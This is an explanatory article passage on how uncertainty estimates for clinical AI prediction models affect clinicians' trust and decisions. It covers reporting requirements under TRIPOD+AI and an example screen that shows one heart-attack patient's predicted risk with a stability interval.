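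Clinicians' reactions to uncertainty estimates vary with the task and the display. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, a qualitative study, found that understanding the uncertainty in predictions was central to building trust. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), nurses who assessed the system found simple intervals unclear and of little clinical value. They rated intervals adjusted by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set the width, as clear, trustworthy and useful. The simple intervals were 0.60 wide on average, so the nurses may have been objecting to how little they could learn from them.

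In two other studies, showing people the uncertainty had opposite effects on trust and confidence. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of outlines a model had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the model's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who saw the uncertainty in a forecast felt less confident in their decisions than those who saw the forecast alone.

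Neither result shows whether people made better decisions. Higher trust and faster review are improvements only if physicians still notice incorrect outlines. In the scheduling study, confidence had no significant relationship with performance, so the drop in confidence may have done no harm.

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring decisions by showing five medical experts images of blood cells with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. When the model was wrong, the experts agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. An uncertainty score is therefore not enough to prevent overreliance, but we can't tell from this study whether it helped, because no group worked without it.

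A planned UCSF trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, will test how clinicians respond to confidence intervals on predictions. About 100 clinicians will assess eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. Only some predictions will have a 95% confidence interval, and half of all predictions will be deliberately misleading. The main outcome is diagnostic accuracy. The trial had not started recruiting when UCSF registered these details. Because its predictions are simulated, it will not test whether any real model's intervals are the right width.

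### What developers have to report

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main reporting guideline for papers on clinical prediction models. Several of its 27 items concern uncertainty. Developers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and discuss how limitations such as sample size affect statistical uncertainty. They should also explain how they chose any thresholds and provide the full model, for instance as a formula or code, so that others can calculate predictions for new patients.

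The guideline mentions reporting individual uncertainty, according to Thomassen and colleagues, but no item in the main checklist requires an interval around an individual patient's risk. A confidence interval for the c-statistic can't replace one, because the c-statistic can be stable while individual risks vary widely. Publishing the full model isn't enough either, unless the developers also release the bootstrap models, the posterior draws or the variance-covariance matrix.

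TRIPOD+AI applies to research papers, not to the screen a doctor sees. Gray and colleagues point out that reporting guidelines for medical AI focus more on development and validation than on deployment. A hospital that wants the software to show intervals for individual patients can make this a condition of purchase.

### A report for one patient

The heart attack patient whose risk came from a model built on 500 people is a good test case because the interval was so wide. The table gives an example of what the doctor's screen could show. The risk, interval and model description are from Riley and colleagues. The treatment threshold, local check and attribution are invented.

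| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Predicted risk | Of 100 patients with these characteristics, the model predicts that 24 will die within 30 days. |
| Interval | 95% stability interval for the risk: 8% to 58%. The middle 95% of refitted models gave predictions in this range. |
| Similar patients | The prediction is about as precise as a death rate observed in 11 similar patients. |
| What was varied | The 500 patients used to build the model and the weights fitted to them, in 10,000 bootstrap repetitions. |
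| What was not varied | The eight candidate predictors, the type of model, the way hospitals measured the predictors, and the population. The data come from a trial published in 1993. |
| Local check | Nobody has compared this model's predictions with outcomes at this hospital. |
| Decision | The predicted risk is above the treatment threshold of 20%. About a third of the refitted models put it below. Consider a further test if it is quick and safe. |
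| How the model used the predictors | Low blood pressure raised the model's output in 97% of refitted models. This does not make the predicted risk more certain, and it does not show that raising the blood pressure would improve survival. |

The "third" in the decision row is a rough estimate from the interval, assuming the log-odds are normally distributed. Developers with the saved models could count the share exactly. They should also report the average risk over those models if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the fitted equation's estimate.

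If a patient asks how sure the doctor is, a shorter version would be enough: "Out of 100 people like you, we expect about 24 to die within 30 days. We have information on very few people like you, so the true number could be much lower or higher." The doctor can add the range of 8 to 58 if the patient wants it.

Developers should show the attribution in a separate part of the screen from the predicted risk. If they show an interval for the attribution, they should label the interval as the variation in a predictor's contribution between refitted models and avoid the word "confidence". The 97% for blood pressure and the interval from 8% to 58% describe the same patient and the same refitted models, and a doctor who saw only the 97% could easily think the prediction was precise.
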